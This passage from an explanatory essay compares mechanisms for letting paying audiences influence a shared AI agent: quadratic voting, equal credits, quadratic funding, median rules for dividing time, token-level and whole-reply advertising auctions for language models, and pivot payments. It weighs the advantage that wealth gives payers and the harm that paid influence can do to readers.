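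To see how many votes people will buy, suppose one more vote raises the chance of getting the preferred outcome by *p*, and that outcome is worth *W* dollars to the buyer. Then *v* votes bring an expected benefit of *pWv* and cost *v*², so the buyer wants to make

*pWv* − *v*²

as large as possible. Each further vote is worth *pW*. The price of a little more voting power, per vote, is 2*v*, which rises steadily with the number already bought. The buyer stops when the two are equal:

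*v* = *pW*/2.

A person who values the outcome twice as much therefore buys twice as many votes. If *p* is the same for everybody, each side's votes are proportional to the total dollar value its voters place on the outcome, so the option worth more in total wins. This works without voters stating their values or the operator knowing them.

Only a squared price leads people to buy votes in proportion to how much they value the outcome. At a flat price of $1 a vote, a person buys no votes if *pW* is below $1, and if it is above $1, keeps buying until the result is nearly certain. With a cubed price, a person who values the outcome four times as much buys only twice as many votes.

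This corrects the earlier majority vote, in which 60 viewers who would each gain 1 unit of welfare from the project outvoted 40 who would each gain 5 from the stunt. If everyone has the same income, a unit is worth $1, and *p* is 0.01, then the 60 buy 0.005 votes each and the 40 buy 0.025 each, so the stunt wins by 1 vote to 0.3.

### The running example again

Now take the wealthy viewer and the 99 others, still with *p* at 0.01.

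| | Value of winning | Votes each | Votes in total | Paid in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 viewers, for the project | $1 each | 0.005 | 0.495 | about a quarter of a cent |
| 1 wealthy viewer, for the stunt | $200 | 1 | 1 | $1 |

Although the project would produce far more welfare, the stunt wins by about two to one, the same ratio as $200 to $99.

Quadratic voting has picked the option with the higher total willingness to pay, as its inventors designed it to do. It is still better than taking the highest tip first. If the stunt fan had an ordinary income and valued the stunt at $5, they would buy 0.025 votes and lose to the other side's 0.495. Under highest tip first, that $5 would have won.

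The squared price makes it expensive for one person to buy many votes. A dollar from one person buys 1 vote, but the same dollar split equally among 99 people buys almost 10 votes in total. In *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024) see the squared price as softening the advantage of wealthy voters. It does if everyone spends their whole budget, because someone with 100 times the money then gets only 10 times the votes.

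But people in this model don't spend their whole budget. They compare the price with what else the money would do for them, and that depends on wealth. Let *t* be the welfare a person gains from winning and *λ* the welfare an extra dollar brings them, as in Weitzman's formula. The voter now wants to make *ptv* − *λv*² as large as possible and buys

*v* = *pt*/(2*λ*)

votes. For the 99, both *t* and *λ* are 1. For the wealthy viewer, *t* is 5 and *λ* is 1/40. This viewer cares 5 times as much but buys 200 times as many votes, and the remaining factor of 40 comes entirely from wealth.

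The operator could make the price rise even more steeply. With a cubed price, the wealthy viewer would buy about 0.8 votes and the others about 5.7 between them, so the project would win. But it would also win if the $200 came from someone with an ordinary income who really would gain 200 units from the stunt. A steeper price gives more weight to the number of people on each side and less to how strongly they feel, whether or not they are rich. The operator sees the same offer in both cases, so no price schedule can treat them differently.

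### What Lalley and Weyl prove

The argument so far assumed that *p* is the same for everyone. In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2014) drop that assumption and let each person choose the best number of votes, given how the others choose.

Their model has *N* people and two options. Each person's value is private and drawn independently from the same bounded distribution, which everyone knows. A dollar counts the same for everyone. For mathematical convenience, the outcome changes smoothly when the vote is very close instead of flipping at an exact tie. Under these assumptions, they prove that the expected loss from wrong decisions, as a share of the value at stake, shrinks to zero as *N* grows.

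Lalley and Weyl also prove that *p* differs from person to person. When a group leans one way, most people buy very few votes, roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, so the winning side's total stays near a fixed number however large the group is. One person at the far end of the losing side, whom they call an extremist, may then find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. The rule still works in large groups because the chance of having an extremist also falls roughly in proportion to 1/*N*.

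The running example has a likely extremist from the start, and a group of 100 is small for a theorem about what happens as *N* grows. A shared *p* of 0.01 is also a poor fit. For an evenly divided group where people typically have about $2 at stake, Lalley and Weyl's approximation puts *p* at about 0.14 with 100 voters and at 0.01 only with about four million.

The size of *p* doesn't affect who wins if everyone has the same *p*, because it multiplies both sides equally. Differences in *p* between people matter more. If the wealthy viewer knew that the others would buy 0.495 votes in total, half a vote would be enough and would cost 25 cents. If the 99 expected this, they could each buy slightly more, and the wealthy viewer would want to respond. With so few people, the result depends on what each side guesses about the other.

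Most of the proof's assumptions are reasonable for a large, anonymous audience, but the one about money is not, and making the audience larger doesn't help. If one viewer in a hundred is wealthy and wants stunts, an audience of ten thousand includes a hundred such viewers, and the stunt still wins two to one.

### Objections to selling votes at any price

In *Ethical Considerations on Quadratic Voting* (2017), the philosopher Ben Laurence and the economist Itai Sher compare quadratic voting for money with majority rule, looking first at which produces more welfare. They conclude that quadratic voting does better if preferences have nothing to do with wealth, but that majority rule may do better if rich and poor people want different things.

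For example, suppose a tenth of the 60 and a tenth of the 40 are wealthy, and each wealthy person buys 40 times as many votes as others who care equally. Both sides' totals then grow by the same factor, so the stunt still wins by a ratio of 200 to 60, in line with welfare. In the running example, the extra votes don't cancel out because the only wealthy person wants the stunt.

An operator can check for this by looking at which kinds of request attract the large payments. Selling votes will distort the agent's choices very little if big and small spenders ask for much the same things, but a lot if only the big spenders ask for stunts.

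Laurence and Sher's second objection is about legitimacy. They argue that people who live under a decision need to be able to accept how it was made, and that efficiency alone doesn't secure this. Where wealth is unequal, that acceptance is hard to achieve under any system of buying votes, including one with a squared price. A poor resident who loses a vote on what the town's agent investigates can fairly complain that the winner had more money, even if the result was efficient.

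Defenders of quadratic voting reply that rich people already buy political influence through lobbying and donations, without a squared price to limit how much they buy. That may be a good argument for using quadratic voting in a legislature where lobbying is already common, but it is weaker for a new AI agent, whose operator can decline to sell votes.

Another reply is that the money can go back to the voters. In the version Georgescu and colleagues describe, each person's payment is split equally among everybody else. Here, the wealthy viewer's $1 would give each of the others about one cent for a loss they value at $1. Refunds are small because payments are small, and they report that payments shrink further as the group grows.

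The best reply is to accept the point about wealth and stop selling votes. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Nicholas Stephanopoulos proposed keeping the squared price but giving everyone an equal budget of credits that nobody can buy. This answers both objections as far as money is concerned, but the operator no longer earns anything from votes.

The objection about legitimacy is weak for an agent that sings songs, and its operator could reasonably sell votes if big and small spenders want similar things. The operator of a town's agent should use credits instead.

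### Equal credits over several questions

Credits need more than one question to work. With a single question, nobody has a reason to save any, so everyone spends them all and casts the same number of votes, and the result is majority rule. With several questions, spending credits on one leaves fewer for the others.

Suppose the agent's viewers will decide what it does for four hours this month, and each viewer gets 100 credits. A viewer who cares equally about all four hours can cast 5 votes on each, using 25 credits each time, while a viewer who cares about only one can use all 100 credits to cast 10 votes on it. In the running example, if the wealthy viewer puts all 100 credits on the stunt and the other 99 viewers spread theirs evenly, the project wins by 495 votes to 10.

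The 99 wouldn't need to spend that much. If each put one credit on the project, it would win by 99 votes to 10. If the operator allowed fractions, they could beat the same opponent with about one credit in total, compared with just over 100 in the equal-budget auction described earlier.

Credits can also let a minority win when it cares more. Suppose the 60 viewers who mildly prefer the project care equally about all four hours, while the 40 who want the stunt care five times as much about that hour as about the others.

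| | Votes each on the stunt hour | Votes each on each other hour | Credits used, each | Total votes on the stunt hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 viewers, for the project | 5 | 5 | 100 | 300 |
| 40 viewers, for the stunt | 9 | 2 | 93 | 360 |

The stunt wins 360 to 300, but winning leaves the 40 with less influence over the rest of the month. If the two groups disagree about another hour, the 60 win that one 300 to 80.

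However, credits show only how much a person cares about one question compared with the others. If the 40 cared five times as much as the 60 about every hour, they would spread their credits evenly too, cast 200 votes against 300 and lose all four, even though they had more welfare at stake each time. With money, people who care more about everything can spend more, but an operator can't tell them from people who are just richer. The operator therefore has to risk either overlooking how much people care overall, by using credits, or mistaking wealth for caring, by using money.

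The choice of questions also matters. If the operator lists three hours that only one group cares about, that group will have fewer credits left for the fourth. Georgescu and colleagues show that when a question has more than two options, voters can sometimes gain by putting more votes on a compromise than on their favorite. Questions with two options avoid that problem. The operator should publish the whole list of questions before anyone votes.

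### What happens when people use credits

Several studies suggest that people can express strong preferences this way. In *Quadratic Voting in the Wild* (2017), Quarfoot and colleagues randomly gave people a survey with either quadratic credits or an ordinary agreement scale. The credits showed more clearly what the most motivated people wanted. In *I Can Show What I Really Like* (2021), Cheng and colleagues found in two experiments with online workers that answers given with enough credits matched people's behavior more closely than ordinary ratings did. But these were surveys, so nobody had a reason to vote strategically.

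In *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting* (2019), Casella and Sanchez asked Californians about four proposals for the state's 2016 ballot and used the answers to simulate thousands of elections. Quadratic voting produced more welfare on average than majority rule. It also produced more on average than a simpler system that gives each voter a few bonus votes to use where they like. But quadratic voting let a minority win when that lowered overall welfare more often than the bonus-vote system did.

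Casella and colleagues, in their work on vote markets, report that in laboratory tests of other rules that link votes on several questions, groups came very close to the welfare that theory predicted, even when people didn't follow the predicted strategies exactly. An operator therefore needn't worry much if viewers can't work out the best way to spend 100 credits.

In April 2019, the Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives had more bills than the state could pay for. Each member received 100 credits to spend on votes for a list of 107 bills. A member could cast 9 votes for one bill and 3 for another, or 5 votes for each of four bills. An equal-pay bill came first with 60 votes, and nobody put all their credits on one bill.

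The exercise gave the caucus the ranking it needed, and it shows that busy people can manage the rule. It doesn't show that the ranking was better than an ordinary vote would have produced, because the members didn't hold an ordinary vote for comparison. They also belonged to one party and knew each other, which must have made the result easier to trust than it would be among strangers on a livestream.

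P5, the trial that Fakhr asked Hudson about, tested influence without payment on an actual AI artist. Anyone could join and comment, and people who put in more effort had more influence. Participants gave so much feedback that the system almost always had some to work with, and it produced more than 6,500 versions of its work. Votes then decided the final 22 pieces, and a few people made extra accounts to push up their favorites.

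One participant wanted a cartoon of a giraffe and an elephant to make the final 22 but not to come first. As it rose, other people noticed it and voted for it too. The participant tried to withdraw votes, but the cartoon still won. An operator can reduce this momentum by hiding running totals until voting closes, and P5 suggests that credits would need the same precaution.

### Quadratic funding

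Votes suit questions where one side has to lose. If viewers can instead pay for more hours of whatever they like, the problem is that each of them would rather let the others pay. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, and the economists Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed a solution in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2019). People give money to projects, and a separate fund tops up the gifts so that each project receives

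(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

dollars, where *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the individual gifts. The top-up is this total minus the gifts themselves. They call the rule quadratic funding.

If 99 viewers give the community project $1 each, the square roots of their gifts add up to 99 and the project receives 99², or $9,801. The viewers gave $99, so the fund adds $9,702. If only the wealthy viewer supports the stunt, with $200, squaring the square root of that single gift gives $200 again, so the fund adds nothing.

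The large top-up gives viewers a selfish reason to contribute. Suppose an hour of the agent costs $50 and is worth $1 to each viewer. Without matching, a viewer's dollar buys a fiftieth of an hour, which is worth only 2 cents to that viewer. With matching, at the margin, each dollar from any of the 99 adds $99 to the total. At that rate, a dollar buys almost two hours, worth about $1.98 to the viewer who gave it.

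If an hour costs $115, as it does at AI Village, $99 buys only 0.86 hours and the gift is no longer worthwhile. The gift is worthwhile only when an hour costs less than $99, which is what an hour is worth to all 99 viewers together. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl prove more generally that, under their assumptions, self-interested givers fund each project up to the point where another dollar would bring the group less than a dollar of benefit.

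Under those assumptions, a dollar is again worth the same to everyone, so quadratic funding doesn't remove the advantage of wealth. It favors wide support and gives a single rich giver no help, but two viewers who each give $200 to stunts would attract $400 from the fund, slightly more than 20 viewers giving $1 each would attract. The rule also gives people no way to oppose a project, and it relies on the operator knowing that 99 gifts come from 99 people.

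The $9,702 has to come from somebody other than the givers. A sponsor could provide it, or the operator could use profits from selling prompts or priority. If the operator instead charged every viewer an equal share, each would pay about $97. The theory would then no longer hold, because it assumes that people ignore their own share of the matching money.

Few sponsors will promise an unlimited sum, so most operators would have to set a fixed pool and divide it in proportion to the amounts the formula produces. Suppose the pool is $500, and four other viewers each give $25 to a music project. The formula would give the community project $9,702 and the music project $300, so they get $485 and $15 from the pool.

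A fixed pool limits what the sponsor spends but removes most of the incentive to give. If one of the 99 gives $2 instead of $1, the unlimited fund adds $81 to the community project. The fixed pool adds 12 cents, because the project was already getting nearly all of it. The pool still directs money to projects that many people support, but viewers are once again better off leaving the giving to others.

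## Dividing the agent's time and blending its output

A vote gives the whole hour to one side, but an operator allocating a week of the agent's time can split it between the project and stunts. If the agent is writing a text, several payers can each influence part of the wording. In both cases the simplest rule is an average weighted by payment, but payers can exploit it by exaggerating what they want.

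### Why an average invites exaggeration

Suppose three people pay for ten hours of work from an agent, which will split the time between the community project and stunts. Ana and Ben pay $10 each and Carl pays $20. Ana wants nine hours to go to the project, Ben wants seven and Carl wants four.

Carl paid twice as much as each of the others, so a payment-weighted average counts his request twice. The project gets (9 + 7 + 4 + 4)/4, or six hours, which is two more than Carl wants. If he asks for zero instead, the average falls to four. Ana and Ben can respond by asking for ten hours each, which raises it to five. Nobody can then do better by changing their request, but the operator has learned only that two people prefer the project and one prefers stunts.

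Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, study rules that remove this incentive. With two tasks, the operator can take a median instead of an average, after adding some fixed requests that the researchers call phantoms. In the example there are four requests, counting Carl's twice, and the operator adds five phantoms spaced evenly from zero to ten. In order, the nine numbers are

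0, 2.5, 4, 4, **5**, 7, 7.5, 9, 10

and the project gets the middle one, five hours. Carl gains nothing by asking for zero, because his requests were already below the middle. If he asks for more than five, the result moves further from what he wants. Ana and Ben are in the same position on the other side.

A second rule gives the same answer without phantoms. The project gets the largest share x of the time such that the people who want it to get at least x supplied at least x of the money. Ana and Ben want five hours or more and supplied half the money, so the project gets half the time. If Carl paid $30, they would have supplied only 40% of the money and the project would get four hours. That is Carl's ideal, so he has no reason to pay more than $30.

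The median gives the same five hours that the average reached once everyone had exaggerated, but the operator now has honest requests to plan with. Freeman and colleagues prove that, for two tasks, among rules that treat everyone alike and whose results never jump, only the one with evenly spaced phantoms is both truthful and proportional. A rule is proportional if, when each person wants all the time spent on one task, each task's share of the time equals its share of the supporters.

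### Three or more tasks

With more tasks, the separate medians may not add up to the hours available. Suppose Ana wants only the project, Ben only stunts and Carl only songs, and all three pay the same. For each task, two of the three people ask for zero hours, so every median is zero and none of the agent's time is assigned.

Freeman and colleagues solve this by starting all the phantoms at zero and raising them until the medians add up to the full ten hours. Each task then gets a third of the time. People's requests affect where the phantoms stop, but the researchers prove that this doesn't give anyone a new way to cheat.

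The proof assumes that people judge a timetable by adding up the gaps between the hours they wanted for each task and the hours they got. This is reasonable for songs, but it poorly describes a stunt that takes two hours to set up and is worthless if it gets only one.

Freeman and colleagues give everyone the same weight. *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) extends the results to people who contribute different amounts. It treats a person who pays $20 as two people who each pay $10 and want the same thing. It shows that if no single person can gain by lying, then no group of people with identical wishes can gain by lying together. Median rules therefore stay truthful when money sets the weights, because a large payer is equivalent to such a group.

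The proof takes the payments as given, though, so it doesn't show how much Carl will choose to pay, or whether Ana will pay anything if she expects Ben to.

Cembrano and colleagues also calculate how much welfare a proportional rule can lose. With *m* tasks, the best possible division produces at most (√*m* + 1)/2 times as much welfare as their truthful rule, UtilProp. This limit is about 1.2 times with two tasks and 2 times with nine. No other proportional rule has a better worst case.

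When payments are unequal, the "welfare" in this guarantee counts each person's satisfaction in proportion to what they paid. Suppose the viewers in the running example are dividing 100 hours of the agent's time. The 99 who want the project pay $1 each, and the wealthy viewer who wants stunts pays $200.

| | Hours of project | Hours of stunts | Satisfaction weighted by payment | Actual welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
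| All stunts | 0 | 100 | 20,000 | 500 |
| Proportional to payment | 33 | 67 | about 16,700 | about 3,600 |
| One share per person | 99 | 1 | about 10,000 | about 9,800 |
| All project | 100 | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

A proportional split scores 17% lower than all stunts on the payment-weighted measure. In actual welfare, it is about seven times better than all stunts, though still far worse than giving each person an equal share. These figures assume that the hundredth hour of a task is worth as much as the first. If an operator is going to let money set the weights, dividing the agent's time does much less damage than giving all of it to the highest bidder.

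Payers may also want a promise that their money won't fund things they dislike. Cembrano and colleagues call a division of time decomposable if it can be funded this way, with each person's contribution going only to tasks that get no more time than that person wanted. They prove that a rule that always produces decomposable divisions can't be truthful if it treats all tasks alike.

The proof uses two people with equal contributions. In a 24-hour version, the first wants 12 hours on each of two tasks, and the second wants 8 hours on each of those two and a third. The rule must give every task 8 hours, so the first person gets 16 of the hours they wanted. If they instead ask for 10 and 7 hours on their two tasks and 7 on the third, the rule grants that request exactly, and they get 17 of the hours they wanted. An operator must therefore choose between the promise and honest requests. For strangers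 on a livestream, honest requests probably matter more, because few payers will check which task their $10 funded.

### Blending text one word at a time

Advertisers who want to influence the same paragraph can't split it into hours. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, propose an auction that runs again for every token, the word or piece of a word that a language model adds at each step. (These have nothing to do with the crypto tokens that Botto's voters buy.) It works like this:

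1. Each payer supplies a language model that writes the way the payer would like, along with a bid. The model can be an ordinary one with instructions to promote the payer.
2. The operator gives every model the text so far. Each one returns a probability for every possible next token.
3. The operator averages these probabilities, weighting each model by its payer's bid.
4. The operator draws the next token at random from the combined probabilities, adds it to the text and returns to step 2 until the text is finished.

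If payer *i* bids *b*ᵢ and that payer's model gives token *t* the probability *p*ᵢ(*t*), the combined probability is

*q*(*t*) = (*b*₁*p*₁(*t*) + … + *b*ₙ*p*ₙ(*t*)) / (*b*₁ + … + *b*ₙ).

Suppose a town's agent is writing "The easiest way to reach the market is by". A bike shop bids $3 and a bus company bids $1 to influence what comes next.

| Next word | Bike shop's model | Bus company's model | Combined, bids of $3 and $1 | Combined, bids of $3 each |
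|---|---|---|---|---|
| bike | 80% | 10% | 62.5% | 45% |
| bus | 10% | 70% | 25% | 40% |
| foot | 10% | 20% | 12.5% | 15% |

When the bus company raises its bid, every probability moves towards the one its model gave. Dütting and colleagues argue that any reasonable auction needs this property. They start from two simpler requirements. A payer should pay more only when the result is better for them, and if one bid gets a better result than another against some rivals, it should never get a worse result against other rivals. They prove that any auction that meets both requirements is equivalent to one in which a higher bid never makes the result worse for the bidder. Without this property, payers would have to guess whether a larger bid would help or hurt them.

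Some natural rules fail the test, including one that averages the logarithms of the probabilities. Suppose two payers both want a certain word to have a 50% chance but disagree about two others, with one wanting 40% and 10% and the other wanting the reverse. With equal bids, the logarithmic rule gives the first word a chance of about 56%, even though both payers wanted 50%.

### What the payers are charged

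In a second-price auction like Arbitrum's, the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Dütting and colleagues apply the same idea to each token. They hold the random draw fixed and charge a payer the lowest bid that would still have changed the token.

Say the draw is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent writes "bike" if the number is below that word's probability. If the bus company bid nothing, "bike" would have an 80% chance. Its $1 bid lowers this to 62.5%. There are three cases:

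- If the draw is 0.5, the agent writes "bike" with or without the bid, and the company pays nothing.
- If the draw is 0.9, the agent would have written something else anyway, and the company again pays nothing.
- If the draw is 0.7, the bid changes the word. A bid of 50 cents would have been just enough to bring the chance of "bike" down to 70%, so the company pays 50 cents.

The company's bid changes the word 17.5% of the time, and its average charge across all draws is about 8 cents. Charging this way only works if influence rises steadily with the bid, since otherwise there might be no single bid at which the word changes.

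The rule charges payers for changing the text, but not for any harm to the reader. If the bus takes twice as long as cycling, the 50-cent charge doesn't reflect the reader's lost time.

### How the blended advertisements turned out

Dütting and colleagues tried the auction on a custom version of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. They invented an airline (Alpha Airlines) and a hotel (Beta Resort) and had the model write one-sentence advertisements about Hawaii at various splits of the total bid. With the ordinary average, the text mentioned both companies when Alpha's share of the bids was between 40% and 75%, and only the hotel when it was 25%. With the logarithmic rule, both companies appeared only when the bids were nearly equal.

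When the researchers replaced the airline with a competing hotel, Gamma Hotel, no advertisement promoted both bidders. When the bids were close to equal, the ordinary average produced an advertisement for a "Gamma Resort" and a "Beta Hotel", neither of which was a bidder, by mixing up the names. When Gamma had 40% of the bids, the advertisement promoted only Gamma.

The demonstration shows that blending can produce readable text, but it includes only one example for each setting, and nobody bid real money. It should also worry an operator that one example offered a week at the resort for $1,000 and others offered 20% off, though the instructions gave the model no prices or discounts. Newer models would probably confuse fewer names, but an operator would still need to check every offer before publishing it.

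The auction has a deeper problem if payers can choose what their models output. Dütting and colleagues assume that the operator knows each payer's true model, and they think a payer is unlikely to be able to distort one usefully. But the combined probability is a payment-weighted average, like the one Carl exploited. If the bus company submits a model that always outputs "bus", the chance of that word rises from 25% to 32.5% with the same $1 bid, and the average charge rises by only about 2 cents.

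*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) makes the same criticism and adds two others. A payer could pay for every word of "For the cheapest flights to Hawaii, book via" and then lose the next word to a rival. Each payer also spends more as the text gets longer.

### Choosing among whole replies

Soumalias and colleagues avoid these problems by having payers compete over complete replies. In their system, MOSAIC, a model writes several candidate replies to a user's question, and each payer reports how much each candidate is worth to them. The operator also has a reference model, which writes as the agent would if nobody paid. MOSAIC then picks one candidate at random, favoring those that payers value more and to which the reference model assigns a higher probability.

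With enough candidates, the chance of giving reply *y* becomes proportional to

*P*(*y*) × *e*^(*R*(*y*)/*τ*),

where *P*(*y*) is its probability under the reference model and *R*(*y*) is the total value that payers place on it. The operator chooses *τ*, which sets how strongly the system holds to the reference model.

For example, suppose a question has two possible replies. The reference model gives a plain reply 90% of the time and one that recommends a certain shop 10% of the time. The shop is the only payer, and a recommendation is worth $2 to it.

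| *τ* | Chance of recommending the shop | Shop's average payment |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 14% | $0.04 |
| $2 | 23% | $0.15 |
| $1 | 45% | $0.41 |
| $0.50 | 86% | $0.79 |

The payment comes from a formula that makes honest reporting the best choice for each payer on average, whatever the others report. With one payer it is the average value the payer gets from the chosen reply, minus

*τ* × ln(average of *e*^(*r*/*τ*)),

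where *r* is the payer's value for a reply and the average is over the replies the agent would have given without the payer. At a *τ* of $1, that is $0.90 − $0.49. Soumalias and colleagues rejected the better-known pivot payment, which charges payers for the loss they cause to others, because it guarantees honesty only if the system finds the best possible reply. Their own payments work even with a few candidates.

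The shop pays even though it has no rival, because its bid has to outweigh the reference model. This gives the operator income, but also a reason to weaken the reader's protection. In this example, income is highest when *τ* is about 45 cents and the agent recommends the shop nine times in ten. An operator of such a system should fix *τ* in advance, publish it, and not let the people responsible for revenue change it.

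A business may also feel forced to take part. Soumalias and colleagues point out that advertisers who stay out can end up worse off than if the auction didn't exist, because the reply then favors their competitors. So some of the operator's income may come from businesses that would rather nobody could pay for influence.

The researchers tested MOSAIC with Llama 2, a now-old open-weight model from Meta. They ran 50 questions with 25 random seeds each, 1,250 runs in all, with two invented advertisers per question. The results depended most on whether the model writing the candidates had descriptions of the advertisers. Judged by the system's own target, four candidates written with descriptions gave better results than 20 written without them. Twenty candidates came close to the researchers' estimate of the best achievable result, using about as much computation as five ordinary replies. Without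 descriptions, the candidates seldom mentioned the advertisers, so the advertisers had little to buy.

They also adjusted the payments so that an advertiser with nothing to gain from any candidate would pay nothing and receive nothing. With this change, the correlation between how much an advertiser valued the replies and how much it gained by taking part rose from 0.4 to 0.8. The adjustment discourages irrelevant advertisers, such as one selling internet security to a person who asked about music lessons.

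These results are about computation and incentives. The researchers calculated the advertisers' values from the probability their models gave each reply, so no business had to decide what a mention was worth.

### When payers know something useful

Sometimes a payer has information that can improve the answer. A bus company knows which routes are running late, and a shop knows what its customers usually return. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues, 2024) studies payers who have both a stake in the result and private information that would help everyone choose it. The operator wants the information, but payers have a reason to slant it in their own favor.

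Bergemann and colleagues prove that no system of payments based only on what the payers report can always solve this problem. An auction for one advertising slot shows why. Suppose the first advertiser gains $3 from each click and knows that 10% of readers will click its ad, while the second gains $2 from each click and knows that 20% will. Showing the first ad is worth 30 cents on average and showing the second is worth 40 cents, so the second should win.

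Now suppose the winner pays the other advertiser's value per click, but only when someone clicks. The first advertiser can win the slot by claiming that every reader will click. It then pays $2 for each click worth $3 and makes an average of 10 cents each time the advertisement appears.

The researchers' solution is to calculate payments after seeing what readers do. An operator might use clicks, follow-up questions or the time people spend reading. If the operator can accurately estimate what each advertisement would have achieved, it can charge the first advertiser the 40 cents its rival would have gained, and advertisers no longer gain by lying. But nobody clicks on an advertisement that the agent didn't show, so the operator needs data about the losing advertiser from somewhere else.

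In a simple two-payer case, Bergemann and colleagues show that payers receive more for more accurate information and pay more for pulling the result towards their own preference. The charge for bias is a quarter of the squared difference between the two payers' preferences, so doubling the difference quadruples the charge. A payer with good information and little bias could earn money.

This model suits a town's agent better than a livestream's, where payers seldom know anything the audience needs. But nobody has tested the theory on a working assistant, and it depends on what the operator measures. If the operator measures usefulness by clicks, the system will reward persuasive payers as well as well-informed ones, because a reader who believes a misleading claim will also click on the link.

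### Whose interests the formulas contain

None of these systems asks the reader what the answer is worth.

| | What payers submit | What the operator combines | How the reader's interests enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dütting and colleagues | A model and a bid | Probabilities for the next token | They don't |
| Soumalias and colleagues | A value for each candidate reply | Whole replies | Through closeness to the reference model |
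| Bergemann and colleagues | Preferences and information | Preferences over the result, corrected by later data | Through the reference model, and through what payers know about readers |

A reference model is a reasonable starting point, because the operator can train it to be useful. But distance from it is a poor measure of harm. Changing "take it with food" to "take it without food" could harm someone, yet it alters only one word, and the reference model may assign both sentences a high probability. A long, friendly paragraph about a sponsor may be much less likely under the model and still be harmless.

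An operator could add the reference model to the token auction and reserve a fixed share of the weight for it, but this protects readers less than it seems to. Averaging the models' probabilities has the same effect as picking one model at random for each token, in proportion to its weight. Even if payers' models have only 1% of the weight, a 100-token reply has a 63% chance of containing at least one token from them. Most of those tokens will be harmless, because the models' predictions are usually similar, but one of them might be the name of a product.

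With a shared agent, the number of readers matters too. If a thousand people read a reply that is 5 cents less useful to each, they lose $50 in total. The shop in the earlier example paid 41 cents on average, and under the formula a larger audience would not have raised its payment unless the shop valued the recommendation more.

### Loyalty to readers and the cost of free access

Some legal scholars think that paid influence of this kind is wrong even when the harm is small. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argue that companies entrusted with people's data should not use it, or design their products, in ways that conflict with those people's best interests. The argument seems at least as strong for an assistant that gives advice, because people tell it about their health, money and families and can't easily check whether its answer is the best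 one. A patient would object to a doctor who let drug companies bid for words in a prescription, even if the bidding were honest.

Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a general difficulty with duties of loyalty in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). A company that earns its money from advertisers also owes duties to its shareholders, and it may not be able to be loyal to both them and its users. That could be a reason to forbid the business model, or to doubt that a duty of loyalty would change much.

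A shared agent can't be loyal to every reader when they want different things, but it can refuse to give any of them worse information because somebody else paid. If a town's agent followed this rule, the town couldn't sell words in the agent's transport advice, but the rule wouldn't determine how the town divides the agent's time.

The best argument for paid influence is again that it can fund free access, and someone who can't afford a subscription may prefer a slightly slanted answer to none. But an advertisement beside the answer also raises money, without changing the answer. To justify selling influence over the wording, an operator would have to show that the extra income pays for access that separate advertisements couldn't, and that this access is worth more to readers than the accuracy they lose. None of the three auction papers attempts that comparison.

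AI companies' statements suggest that they see the difference. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, it gave wider access as a reason and said that the advertisements would be labelled and separate from the answers, and would not influence them.

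Anthropic went further in February 2026, saying in *Claude is a space to think* that its assistant would carry no advertisements and that advertisers would not influence its replies. It gave the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising would look into possible causes, while one that depended on advertisers would also have a reason to look for something to sell.

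The company that sells advertisements and the one that refuses them both promise to keep advertisers from influencing their answers, and neither describes a product in which payment changes an answer's wording. These are statements of policy rather than results of independent tests, and either company could change its policy.

On a livestream like Neuro-sama's, the audience hears the paid message before the reply, so everyone knows that somebody bought the topic. Readers of a blended paragraph get no such warning, and a "sponsored" label wouldn't show them which words the payment changed. An operator who wants income from text should sell a separate, labelled space next to the answer. If payers want a say in how the agent spends its week, the operator should use the median rule.

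## Charging for harm to people who do not pay

None of the selling rules described so far charges a buyer for the harm the purchase does to everyone else. The standard rule for charging for such harm is the pivot mechanism, which the economists Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves had worked out by 1973. It works if everyone affected reports what they stand to lose, but most people on a livestream won't report this.

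### The pivot mechanism

A pivot payment is a charge equal to the loss that a person's participation causes the other participants, by their own reports. The operator proceeds like this:

1. Ask everyone what each option is worth to them in dollars.
2. Add up the reports and choose the option with the highest total.
3. For each person, work out the highest total the others could have had if that person had stayed away, and subtract the total they get now. The person pays the difference.

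If *v*ⱼ(*x*) is what person *j* reports for option *x*, and *c* is the chosen option, the formula in Novikov's *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) makes person *i* pay

(the largest possible sum of *v*ⱼ(*x*) over everyone except *i*) − (the sum of *v*ⱼ(*c*) over everyone except *i*).

In the running example, 99 viewers report $1 each for the community project and the wealthy viewer reports $200 for the stunt. The stunt wins by $200 to $99. Without the wealthy viewer, the project would have won and been worth $99 in total to the others, so the wealthy viewer pays $99. If any one of the 99 had stayed away, the stunt would still have won, so each of them pays nothing.

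Nobody gains by lying. The wealthy viewer pays $99 whether they report $120 or $1,000, and would lose the stunt by reporting less than $99. Someone who valued the stunt at $80 could win it by exaggerating, but would then pay $99. One of the 99 could save the project by claiming it was worth more than $102 to them, but would then owe $102 to protect something they value at $1.

The rule still chooses the stunt, because it adds up dollars rather than welfare. Charging for harm doesn't correct for differences in wealth unless the money goes to the right people.

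### When the 99 stay silent

Suppose only the wealthy viewer sends in a report. The reported loss is zero, so the wealthy viewer gets the stunt for free, compared with the $1.01 it costs when the agent follows the highest tip. If 30 of the 99 also report, the price is $30.

Parker, Maayan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Audited Auctions* that an advertising auction puts no limit on the harm a winning bid can do to others. Let *v* be what winning is worth to a buyer and *e* the effect on everyone else, which is negative if the advertisement does harm. The sale adds *v* + *e* to total value, but the auction ranks buyers by *v* alone, however negative *e* is.

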